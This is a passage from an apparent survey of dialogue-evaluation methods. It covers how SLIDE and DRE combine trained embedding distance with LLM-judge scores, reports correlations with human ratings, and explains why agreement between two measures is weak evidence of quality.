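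Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that a consistency judge can still penalize a reasonable change. If Mara recommended the north road the day before the flood and advises against it the day after, her two statements conflict but both are correct.

### Combining embedding distance with an LLM's score

Other researchers use both kinds of measure. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SLIDE*, trained a small embedding model to put good responses close to their contexts and word-sharing bad ones further away. The penalty for each example is

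max(0, d(context, good) − d(context, bad) + 0.5),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The small model's score combines this distance with a classifier's probability that the response is good. If that score is at least 0.5, SLIDE uses it alone. If both that score and an LLM judge's score are below 0.5, SLIDE uses the judge's score. If only the small model's score is below 0.5, SLIDE averages the two.

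The LLM judge and the small model make different mistakes, which is the reason for combining them. On DailyDialog++, GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the bad responses but accepted only 80.4% of the good ones. The small model rejected 90.3% of the bad ones and accepted 91.8% of the good ones. In one conversation, a speaker explains when the Dragon Boat Festival takes place, and the other responds, "I did not hear about that." People rated this response 4.70 out of 5 and the small model rated it 4.60, but four versions of LLM judges rated it between 2.25 and 2.75.

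The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of 600 responses from each of three datasets.

| Measure | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word embedding | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.254 |
| BERTScore | 0.419 | 0.465 | 0.525 |
| Trained embedding distance | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.642 |
| Distance and classifier | 0.728 | 0.711 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
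| SLIDE with GPT-4 | 0.773 | 0.713 | 0.711 |

General-purpose similarity did poorly, as it had in Liu and colleagues' study of earlier dialogue systems. Training helped a lot because the model learned which responses suit a context. But the test responses were of the same kinds as those in training. They also included both good and deliberately bad responses, and the gap between these groups probably raises the correlations, much as random responses do.

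Adding the small model improved GPT-4's correlation on DailyDialog++ but reduced it on the other two datasets. GPT-4 had written the test responses for those two, which Zhao and colleagues think gave it an advantage as a judge.

The team's later method, DRE, gives the judge the small model's results and then multiplies the judge's score by a number based on those results. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, this raised the correlations from 0.670, 0.629 and 0.638 to 0.753, 0.730 and 0.747. Showing the judge the results without the multiplication lowered all three. The small model alone reached 0.728, 0.711 and 0.741, so most of the improvement came from it, and the judge added at most 0.025. Current judges are much stronger than Claude 3 Haiku and would probably contribute more.

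### Does agreement confirm both measures?

Mishra and colleagues describe cosine similarity as an independent check on their judge. Agreement between two measures is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A mismatched response is usually on a different topic from its context, which both a judge and an embedding can detect, so their agreement on such responses is weak evidence that either can detect finer differences in quality.

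Suppose a developer tests 100 responses, of which 50 are mismatched, 40 are sound and 10 contradict the game. The judge and the embedding measure both reject every mismatched response and accept every sound one. The judge also rejects two of the contradictions, while the embedding measure rejects none. They agree on 98 responses, with a kappa of 0.96, even though both accept eight of the ten contradictions. A judge that checked only topic would agree with the embedding measure on all 100.

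Something similar happened in the AutoSec-RAN study. One answer identified an attack as man-in-the-middle (secretly intercepting messages) when the correct answer was spoofing. The judge still gave it 0.770, above the pass mark of 0.70, and its cosine similarity to the reference was 0.832. In an example from DRE, a response in a conversation about a weekend in Paris praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. On a scale from 0 to 5, the LLM judge gave this response 4.3 and the small model's classifier gave it 3.4. DRE's combined score was only 1.2, but a developer comparing the two component scores would have seen no reason for concern.

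Disagreements are more useful because they show which responses a person should read.

| | High similarity to the context | Low similarity to the context |
|---|---|---|
| **High judge score** | A good response, or a contradiction that both measures missed | An apt change of subject, or a fluent but irrelevant response that misled the judge |
| **Low judge score** | A contradiction that the judge caught, or a copied line | Probably a mismatched response |

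The developer should also read a random sample of the responses that both measures scored highly, because reading only the disagreements would leave out the contradictions that both missed. The developer should also check each measure separately against human ratings of the system's own responses.
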